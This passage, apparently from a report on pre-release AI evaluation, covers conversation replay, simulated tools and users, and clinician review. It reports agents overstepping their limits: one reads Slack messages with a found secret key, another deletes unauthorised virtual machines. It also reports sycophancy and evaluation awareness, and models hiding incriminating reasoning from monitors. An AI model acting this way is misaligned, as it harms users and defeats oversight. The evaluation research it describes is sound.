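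Changes in the prefixes caused smaller errors, some of which may be avoidable. The rate of a typical fault varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's adjustments to the system prompt may explain part of this. Using only the latest conversations should therefore help, but not with new abilities, because people don't ask an old model for things it can't do.

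### Whether the model notices

Replayed conversations look natural to a model because real people wrote the users' side. Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways, using GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each complete conversation was a test. They also searched the reasoning of the model that had written the answers, first for statements that it was in an alignment test and then for any mention of how somebody might grade or monitor it.

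| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | up to 27% |
| The reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The copy mostly recognised tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the solution in a file with a particular name. The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with schoolwork. On all three measures, the replays were far closer to real use than to the alignment tests.

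These results are for chat with GPT-5.2. Later models, replayed on coding work, have shown more signs of suspecting a test. In 2026 OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several different models did the original work, so part of the increase may come from a habit of Astra's that would also appear in real use. Still, replay is attractive because the model usually doesn't suspect a test, and suspicion in about one task in ten weakens that advantage.

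### Replaying work that uses tools

Coding tasks are harder to replay than chat. An agent, a model that carries out a task by itself, may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. The new model may take different steps from the old one, and then nobody knows what the tools would have returned. OpenAI can't run an untested model on live systems to find out.

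The method uses another language model to simulate the tools. When the candidate model tries to open a file or query a database, this simulator generates the reply. Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The simulator could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual results.

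To test how convincing the simulation was, they showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. A judge that couldn't distinguish them would pick the simulated ending half the time. GPT-5.4 picked it in 11.6% of cases without the extra resources and in 49.5% with all of them.

Later simulations have been a little less convincing. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The simulations haven't necessarily gotten worse, since the new judge may be better at spotting them.

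These replays have shown what an agent might do without letting it do any damage. In one task, a user asked Astra to find out why the system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra searched a running service's settings, found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages without authorisation. The tools were simulated, so it did not access any real messages. Graders flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 answers for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test, so evaluation awareness visible in the reasoning does not explain the improvement.

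There is also some evidence that such forecasts are accurate in practice. Replays indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep its instructions in serious ways more often than GPT-5.5, and when OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. Employees therefore still encountered the behaviour that OpenAI had forecast. One had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on those, possibly losing somebody's unsaved work. OpenAI went ahead with the model, noting that such behaviour was still rare, and advised people who used it for coding to supervise it.

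### Whose conversations OpenAI uses

Replay protects users from the new model's mistakes by testing it on messages they already sent to the old one. The ChatGPT conversations came only from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and identifying information before the replays began, and OpenAI published only overall rates.

These safeguards help, but permission to use data for improving models is much broader than informed consent. People who give it aren't told about a particular study or its risks, and they may not imagine that an unreleased model will one day answer their question about a divorce again. Even with names removed, the details of a conversation could identify somebody. Users may also describe a spouse, a patient or a colleague who gave no permission.

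Respecting users' choices also limits what OpenAI can learn. Williams and colleagues left out users who had refused permission, as well as temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. The forecasts therefore provide little information about someone who uploads a medical report, or who chooses a temporary chat because the subject is embarrassing. The missing conversations probably include some of the most sensitive ones.

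An alternative is to replay conversations that users agreed to make public. WildChat is a collection of about 1 million such conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to ChatGPT models to users who explicitly agreed to have their conversations collected and released without names. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a given fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

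This is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that WildChat conversations also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. WildChat did badly on faults involving tools and longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for other faults. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting.

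The main advantage of WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, is that outsiders can use it to forecast how models will behave. Only the company itself can make forecasts from its private conversations, so the public has to trust its account. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or both methods may mostly measure how competent and careful a model is in general. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

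### Faults that replay misses

The most obvious gap in replay testing is that it can miss rare disasters. OpenAI says that in its experiments replay could not measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million answers a day, a fault slightly rarer than that could happen almost 500 times daily. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in 1 million replays.

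Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which a disaster is likely and then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose the failure happens only in conversations about mixing medicines, which make up 1 in 1,000 of all conversations, and the model fails in 1 in 10,000 of them. A random sample of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average, while 1 million conversations about mixing medicines would contain about 100. Multiplying the failure rate in the medicine conversations by 1/1,000 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. This works only if the developer already suspects which kinds of conversation are risky. A developer can also choose conversations because they went wrong, which finds faults faster but can't predict how common they will be.

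The graders are another weakness. OpenAI runs the same graders before and after the release, so a forecast can look perfect when both figures are wrong. If a grader detects only half the cases of some fault, the measured rate may be 10 per 100,000 in both replay and real use when the true rate is 20. The method's fifth step checks whether the replay resembles real use, but it can't check whether the grader is right.

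To identify several faults, the graders depend on the model's written reasoning. For instance, they count a false statement as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew it was untrue. But models are revealing less in their reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

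If a new model's reasoning reveals less than the old one's, the graders will flag fewer faults and the model will seem to have improved. The check after release would then confirm the false improvement. How much this matters depends on the fault. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat replays, the average error for faults whose grading normally depends on it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, though, Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled.

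Finally, a replay stops after one answer. Even in a long prefix, the old model wrote all the earlier answers, and the user was reacting to those. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that replaying several turns did not meaningfully improve its forecasts. However, the forecasts estimate the share of individual answers that contain a fault, so they can miss harm that comes from many answers that each look acceptable.

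The harm from flattery can build up over several messages or conversations. If OpenAI had replayed old conversations with the sycophantic GPT-4o in April 2025, a grader told to look for flattery would probably have caught the model's praise for the soggy cereal café. The grader could not have seen a user grow more certain with each compliment and return the next day with a bigger plan, because the users in the replayed conversations were not responding to the new model. To continue a conversation past the new model's reply, somebody has to write the user's next message.

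## Simulated users and real conversations continued midway

Another language model can write the user's next message and all later ones. Developers can use this simulated user to run conversations that would be unethical to arrange with real people. They can have the model play someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality, continue for dozens of messages, and repeat the test with every new version of the assistant. If the assistant encourages a delusion, no real user is harmed.

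### How a simulated user works

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical design. An expert on one kind of risk writes a specification with a persona, objectives and tactics, such as gradually revealing a harmful aim. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the user's messages, following the specification and responding to Fable 5.1's answers. Anthropic grades the conversation against written criteria for that kind of risk, and Fable 5.1 passes only if it behaved appropriately throughout.

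A simulated user can put pressure on an assistant without trying to trick it. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), GPT-5.2 played psychiatric patients, including people with generalised anxiety disorder and perfectionism. These patients kept rephrasing their requests for reassurance and pressing for the answer they hoped to hear.

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate patients' inner lives. They started from 516 published psychotherapy cases and represented each patient as a network of causes. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about personal struggles, which deepens the isolation and worsens the anxiety. They marked up to 16% of the causal links as hidden, meaning the patient does not recognise or mention them at first, though the conversation may bring them out. The same patient can therefore open up to one assistant and stay guarded with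 another.

Simulated users also let researchers compare models under nearly the same conditions, which isn't possible with real users because no two of them have the same conversation. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested 77 model versions on 157 simulated users, producing more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

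### Anthropic's well-being tests

Anthropic has published results for several Claude models on sycophancy and on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It tested the models with simulated users and with real conversations that a new model took over midway. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately; a dash means Anthropic gave no figure.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
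|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm: one clearly risky message | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm: simulated conversation | 86% | 78% | – | 56% |
| Suicide and self-harm: real conversation continued midway | 91% | 73% | – | 36% |
| Sycophancy: real conversation continued midway | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | – |

Opus 4.1 looked almost as good as its successors on single messages, but it was 30 percentage points behind Opus 4.5 in simulated conversations. These conversations are harder partly because the user reveals more gradually, and the model has to ask clarifying questions, suggest sources of help without being overbearing, and avoid both refusing too much and sharing too much, all at the same time. Anthropic thinks the newer models improved partly because they had become better at acknowledging what users believe without reinforcing it.

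For the midway test, Anthropic used real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users had shared anonymously through the Feedback button. Older Claude models had written the assistant's side, sometimes badly. Anthropic gave a newer model the conversation so far and had it write what came next, a technique known as prefilling. The newer model treats the old answers as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, so changing direction is harder than responding well from the start.

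This test measures whether a model can recover. Opus 4.5 usually did, while Opus 4.1 failed in nearly two-thirds of cases. Unlike OpenAI's replays of random conversations, the test does not forecast how common a fault will be.

### Why the sycophancy scores were so low

The midway results on sycophancy are surprising because the same models had done very well with simulated users. In that test, one Claude model played out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, another judged the transcript, and people checked some of its verdicts. All three newer models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Yet when Anthropic had them continue old conversations from midway, they corrected course in only 10% to 37% of cases.

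Part of the explanation is how Anthropic chose the conversations. It did not select ones in which the older model had answered inappropriately, as it had for suicide and self-harm, but used a broad set. Many of them may have contained little flattery to correct. If f is the share of conversations that needed a correction and c is the share of those that the model corrected, then

score = f × c

A model that corrected every flattering conversation would still score only 40% if 40% of the conversations were flattering.

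This can't be the whole explanation, however. If all three models continued the same conversations, f was the same for each. Haiku 4.5 scored 37%, and c can't be more than 1, so f must have been at least 0.37. Opus 4.5 therefore corrected at most 0.10/0.37, or 27%, of the conversations that needed correcting. This bound assumes that the grader gave Haiku no credit for needless objections.

Anthropic attributes the differences between the models to a trade-off between warmth and candour. It trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, but found in testing that this could feel excessive to users. It then reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, which probably lowered that model's score. The explanation is plausible. It also describes a familiar temptation to make a model less candid because users prefer agreement, as OpenAI's users had.

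Opus 4.5 apparently seldom starts to flatter a simulated user, but it often continues when the conversation already contains flattery. Its good start helps people who open a new chat, but someone who has spent three weeks discussing a grand theory with an older model, and then switches to Opus 4.5 in the same conversation, needs it to stop the flattery. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed this problem.

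### The tests in 2026

Anthropic continued to test its models with simulated users in 2026. Its June system card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reported that the model had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer service. The September card for Fable 5.1 gives the following rates of appropriate behaviour in simulated conversations:

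| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | not offered there |

The scores in the left-hand column are far below the 86% of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic also tested without a system prompt. This doesn't show that the newer models are worse, because Anthropic routinely revises these tests and warns that scores differ from card to card. Anthropic's section on suicide and self-harm does not report the midway test, so outsiders can't tell whether recovery has improved.

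Fable 5.1 gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single risky messages but behaved appropriately in only 60% of whole conversations. Longer conversations offer more chances to fail, but this explains only part of the gap. If a model had an independent 99.3% chance of getting each answer right, it would get ten in a row right 93% of the time (0.993¹⁰ ≈ 0.93). A 60% success rate over ten answers would mean getting each one right only 95% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tests use different criteria, but each answer also seems harder to get right in a long conversation.

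The margins of error are also wide. If they are ordinary 95% intervals, a margin of 14 points around 60% corresponds to about 50 conversations. With that sample size, Fable 5's perfect score on claude.ai is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%, by the rule of three (3/50). Even this bound assumes that the conversations are independent, but Anthropic's experts write a limited number of scenarios and may generate several conversations from each.

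The system prompt made a large difference in Anthropic's tests. Other companies that build a product on the same model do not get claude.ai's system prompt and must write their own. Transluce had access to the consumer versions of several AI companies' models and found that, apart from banners offering help, these versions were not generally safer than the ones sold to developers. The two findings can both be true, because Transluce tested a wider range of companies and behaviours, and none of the models it tested was newer than July 2026.

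### How simulated users differ from people

Several research teams have examined whether tests with simulated users give the same results as tests with people, mostly using τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer and follows instructions, such as returning one item and exchanging another. Software then checks whether the agent made the right changes in the database. Researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep the rest of the test the same. The participants only pretend to be customers, so the agent's mistakes don't affect real orders or flights.

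In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate over 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could gain about nine points by changing the simulated customer without improving the agent.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For this part they chose 18 tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. The average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. The average was almost the same, 50.6%, for White Americans who spoke Standard American English. It was 39.4% for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, more than ten points below the simulated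 rate, and 33.4% for those aged 55 and over.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel out, so Seshadri and colleagues measured the typical gap between simulated and human success at each level of difficulty. Among participants under 35, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, and 18.9 points both for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indians. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that failed five times out of five was probably hard, but bad luck probably contributed too, so it would succeed more often if repeated. But every group faced the same pool of tasks, so bad luck does not explain why the gap was larger for some groups than for others.

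The simulated customers were also too polite, using phrases like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. When Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each type, they blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people. Real customers more often caused the failure themselves, by misunderstanding the task or carrying out only part of it, and an assistant that will serve the public has to cope with such mistakes.

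*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of 31 simulators and 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. A person might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulator would give the full name, email address, order number and date in its opening message. When something went wrong, people sometimes complained that it was ridiculous, but simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else.

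Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its failure rate was therefore 36.4% with people but 22.2% with the easiest simulator, which missed about two-fifths of the failures. Simulated customers also gave the agent higher ratings. After the conversation, GPT-5.1 rated it far more humanlike than people did, and gave a higher rating for willingness to use it again.

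A developer might instruct the simulator to be ruder and vaguer. When Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt based on their findings, some habits became more human but others became less so, and the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues got somewhat better results by telling simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for some of the groups with the worst fit.

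### Training a model to be a user

One would expect models trained to be good assistants to behave politely. They write complete, orderly messages and rarely end a conversation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They therefore trained a separate model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat. It learned to predict the user's side of a conversation rather than the assistant's, given a general statement of what the user wanted, and it also learned when to end the conversation.

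UserLM-8b's opening messages varied in wording about as much as real users' did, while GPT-4o's were noticeably more repetitive. UserLM-8b also gave the details of its request over several messages. When it replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in coding and mathematics conversations, the GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

Naous and colleagues take the lower score as a more realistic estimate. It may be, but an assistant can also fail because the simulated user is confused. On τ-bench, Zhou and colleagues gave UserLM-8b 62.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, below many ordinary assistants and far below the 92.7 that separate groups of people scored when compared with each other. It sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. It expressed certainty ten times as often as people did and put nearly twice as many names and order numbers in each message. The agent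 did worse with UserLM-8b than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulator's difficulty in following complicated instructions. Only a comparison with people can show whether a harder test is also more realistic.

### Whether the user believes the answer

How much harm a bad answer does depends on whether the person acts on it, so a simulated user would ideally trust the assistant about as much as real people do. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models do by repeating the Rel-A.I. experiment with models in place of its human participants. In the original experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, worded with more or less confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

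The models differed widely. People relied on confidently worded answers about philosophy 89% of the time, but the model Mistral 7B did so only 30% of the time. With hesitant wording, people's reliance fell to 6%, but another model, Phi 3.5, still relied on the answers 73% of the time. The smallest model never relied on an answer. Even the closest model missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

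Predicting how reliance varies between subjects might be enough for some purposes, such as choosing which subjects to study with real people, but the model with the most accurate rates did this worse than simply assuming no variation (an error of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6). Wang and Hu conclude that the models they tested can't replace human measurements. They used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. However, Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably better at imitating users.

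### What an easy user does to a safety estimate

A cooperative simulated user can make an assistant look safer than it is. The danger is easier to recognise when a user writes "I am thinking of killing myself" in the first message than when they mention giving away a pet. A simulated user who drops a bad idea after one polite objection also puts little pressure on a sycophantic model to give in.

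The size of this effect depends on the mix of users. In this invented example, two assistants each talk to users who state their danger openly and users who only hint at it. In the simulation, 80% of users are open about it, but in real life only 30% are.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with open users | 5% | 12% |
| Failures with users who hint | 40% | 20% |
| Overall failures in the simulation | 12% | 13.6% |
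| Overall failures in real use | 29.5% | 17.6% |

The simulation makes both assistants look safer than they are. It also wrongly ranks assistant A as the safer one, because A does especially badly with the kind of user that the simulation underrepresents.

A developer who knew the true mix of users could correct the overall rates by giving more weight to the users who hint, but weighting cannot account for kinds of users the simulation leaves out, such as speakers of a particular dialect.

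Tests with simulated users can also be biased toward finding more failures than ordinary use would. Safety testers often tell simulated users to be persistent or deceptive, and Transluce designed many of its 157 as difficult edge cases. Other collections of hard prompts may have the same bias.

Simulated users are hardest to check against real people where they are most useful. Seshadri and Zhou could hire people to play customers, but nobody can responsibly recruit suicidal people to test whether an untested assistant treats them as it treats a simulation. Li and colleagues instead asked 30 mental health professionals and trainees to interview simulated patients for 15 minutes each. The interviewers rated the SimAI patients 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity, the highest of the four simulators, but 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the other simulators.

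Li and colleagues then used 42 SimAI users and prefilling to test three assistants for the risk of worsening delusions. The risk was highest for GPT-4o, lower for Gemini 3 Pro, and lowest for Claude Opus 4.5. Li and colleagues caution that these results are only as reliable as the simulator, and that simulated patients who seem realistic to professionals may behave as they do for different reasons than real patients.

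To make its simulated users more realistic, Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss their mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Such information can show how people in distress begin a conversation, what they ask for and how openly they describe their situation, but not how they would have reacted to a new model's answer, because they never received it.

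## Large-scale human review of answers to people in distress

A simulated user can elicit a model's answer to someone in crisis, but someone still has to judge whether the answer is acceptable. In 2025, while working on an update to GPT-5 that it released in ChatGPT on 3 October, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists rate the answers that old and new models gave to hard prompts. This kind of review lets professionals look for bad answers without anyone in distress having to receive them first.

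### How the review worked

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of risk: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, in which attachment to the chatbot displaces a person's relationships or obligations. For each risk, OpenAI wrote a guide describing the warning signs and good and bad answers, and outside experts checked its definitions. In one example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. A good answer takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this, then offers ways to calm down and suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

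OpenAI collected prompts that were likely to draw out bad answers, trained the model to handle such cases better and compared the versions. More than 170 clinicians took part, but not all of them rated answers; some wrote ideal answers or gave general advice. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.

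Alongside these figures, OpenAI published automated graders' scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations for each risk, and estimates of how much the answers had improved in real use.

| Risk | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated graders: acceptable answers from GPT-5, August and October | Real use: estimated drop in faulty answers since August |
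|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 answers) | 27% and 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 answers) | 77% and 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% and 97% | about 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the automated tests, which produced the most impressive-looking scores, were built around cases the company's existing models were handling badly. An old model is bound to do poorly on prompts chosen for its failures. Some of those failures were probably due to chance, so scores might have risen somewhat without any update. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to track its progress. A high score therefore shows that the model learned OpenAI's definitions, but not whether a clinician would like its answers.

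The clinicians' ratings are better evidence on that point, but OpenAI gave them only as relative reductions. A 39% cut could mean that undesired answers fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. Anyone deciding whether the new model was good enough, not just better, would need to know which. GPT-4o was also a weak baseline, given its history of flattery. OpenAI also does not say whether the clinicians finished their review before users received the update on 3 October.

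The improvement has some outside support. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an MIT lab found the new model significantly better in conversations that imitated mental health crises.

### Why random samples are little use

OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) puts the second group at roughly 1.2 million people a week. That implies about 800 million weekly users, of whom about 560,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

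The signs are rarer still in individual messages, because even people in crisis write about other things. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages and explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05%. If the clinicians had reviewed answers to 1,800 random messages, they could have expected 0.9 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.18 with signs of psychosis or mania. They would have had to read nearly 7 million random messages to find 677 with signs of psychosis or mania.

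Software can search for these messages, but they are so rare that many of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It finds 99 of the 100 but also flags about 10,000 others, so only about one flagged message in a hundred shows such signs. Even if the detector wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the rest, about half of its flags would be false, and estimating prevalence by counting flags would give about twice the true figure.

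OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. A detector can also miss real cases, because it finds only the signs that its designers thought of. A user who hints at suicide in an unfamiliar way may therefore be missing from the estimates, and perhaps from the test prompts too.

Choosing hard prompts gives clinicians enough cases to compare two models, but the results don't provide a base rate for ordinary use. OpenAI's estimates for real use are based on ordinary conversations, but they rely on automated measurement, and the people in those conversations had already received the new model's answers.

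### What 74% agreement is worth

When two clinicians rated the same answer as desirable or undesirable, they agreed in 71–77% of cases. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The middle of OpenAI's range is 74% agreement. If each clinician finds half of the answers acceptable, they will agree by chance in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of cases, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.48. If each finds 80% acceptable, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and kappa falls to (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

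OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", but it did not publish the share of acceptable answers, so outsiders can't calculate kappa. Because the prompts were hard, a split closer to even between acceptable and unacceptable answers is plausible, at least for the older model. For comparison, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report that their experts' majority verdict matched an automated judge's in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667.

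Kappa can also understate agreement when one label is much more common than the other. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 clinical cases and agreed in 90.4% of them on whether the notes contained enough information for a diagnosis. If one label had made up 95% of each psychiatrist's ratings, chance agreement would have been 90.5% and kappa about zero, despite their high agreement. The study instead used Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance.

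Does disagreement on this scale undermine OpenAI's result? It doesn't if the clinicians' errors are random. Suppose each of them misjudges 15% of answers, independently of the others. Two clinicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, about what OpenAI observed. Suppose also that the old model really gives bad answers to 40% of the prompts and the new one to 10%, a cut of 75%. The clinicians would measure

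old model: 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 43%

new model: 0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 22%

and report a cut of only 49%. Random errors make a real improvement look smaller than it is.

More worryingly, clinicians may disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder.

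Interviews showed that the psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all answers 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Hiring more raters would not settle this disagreement, and the average score of 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. Psychiatrists have long disagreed when diagnosing patients, too. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, in which agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

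Raters agree much more when the criteria are more specific. Bentley and colleagues gave six clinicians a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts when it should have. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Any two gave the same rating about 83% of the time. With four ratings to choose from, they would have agreed about 28% of the time by chance, so agreement corrected for chance was 0.77. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports kappas, which also correct for chance, from 0.64 for whether an answer named the danger to 0.82 for whether it gave a specific place to turn to.

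But reviewers can agree more easily on whether an answer contains a crisis number than on whether it would help. A psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues pointed out that a safe answer can be so cold that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts agreed well on how far an answer soothed the user (0.80) but much less on how far it endorsed the user (0.40, with a wide margin of error). Endorsement is the quality closest to sycophancy, so clinicians may be least consistent in judging the fault that OpenAI's A/B test had missed. Even with the detailed form, Bentley and colleagues found that the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

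The clinicians' finding that the new GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o is fairly solid because it is based on many ratings and the difference was large. One clinician's rating of a single answer is much weaker evidence.

### Asking ordinary people

Some disputes about good answers depend on values rather than clinical knowledge, such as whether an assistant should take sides on a political question or discuss someone's religion. Experts have no special authority over values, so OpenAI asked the public. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 invented prompts and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

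People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, particularly on honesty and fairness. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Criticism of such theories overlaps with the clinicians' work because an assistant talking to someone with a delusion also has to decide how bluntly to contradict a belief.

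In response to the survey, OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec. It rejected other proposals, partly because of risks that participants could not see from a single prompt, such as large-scale political manipulation. The survey used a language model to interpret rules that leave much unspecified, and all participants had to read English.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why people preferred one answer to another. Participants also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid) to +10 (include), and could add their own. The criteria often conflicted. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user had asked for it, and another was to explain the Islamic background. The researchers also made a shorter set of up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which they say often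 reflects the group's dominant views.

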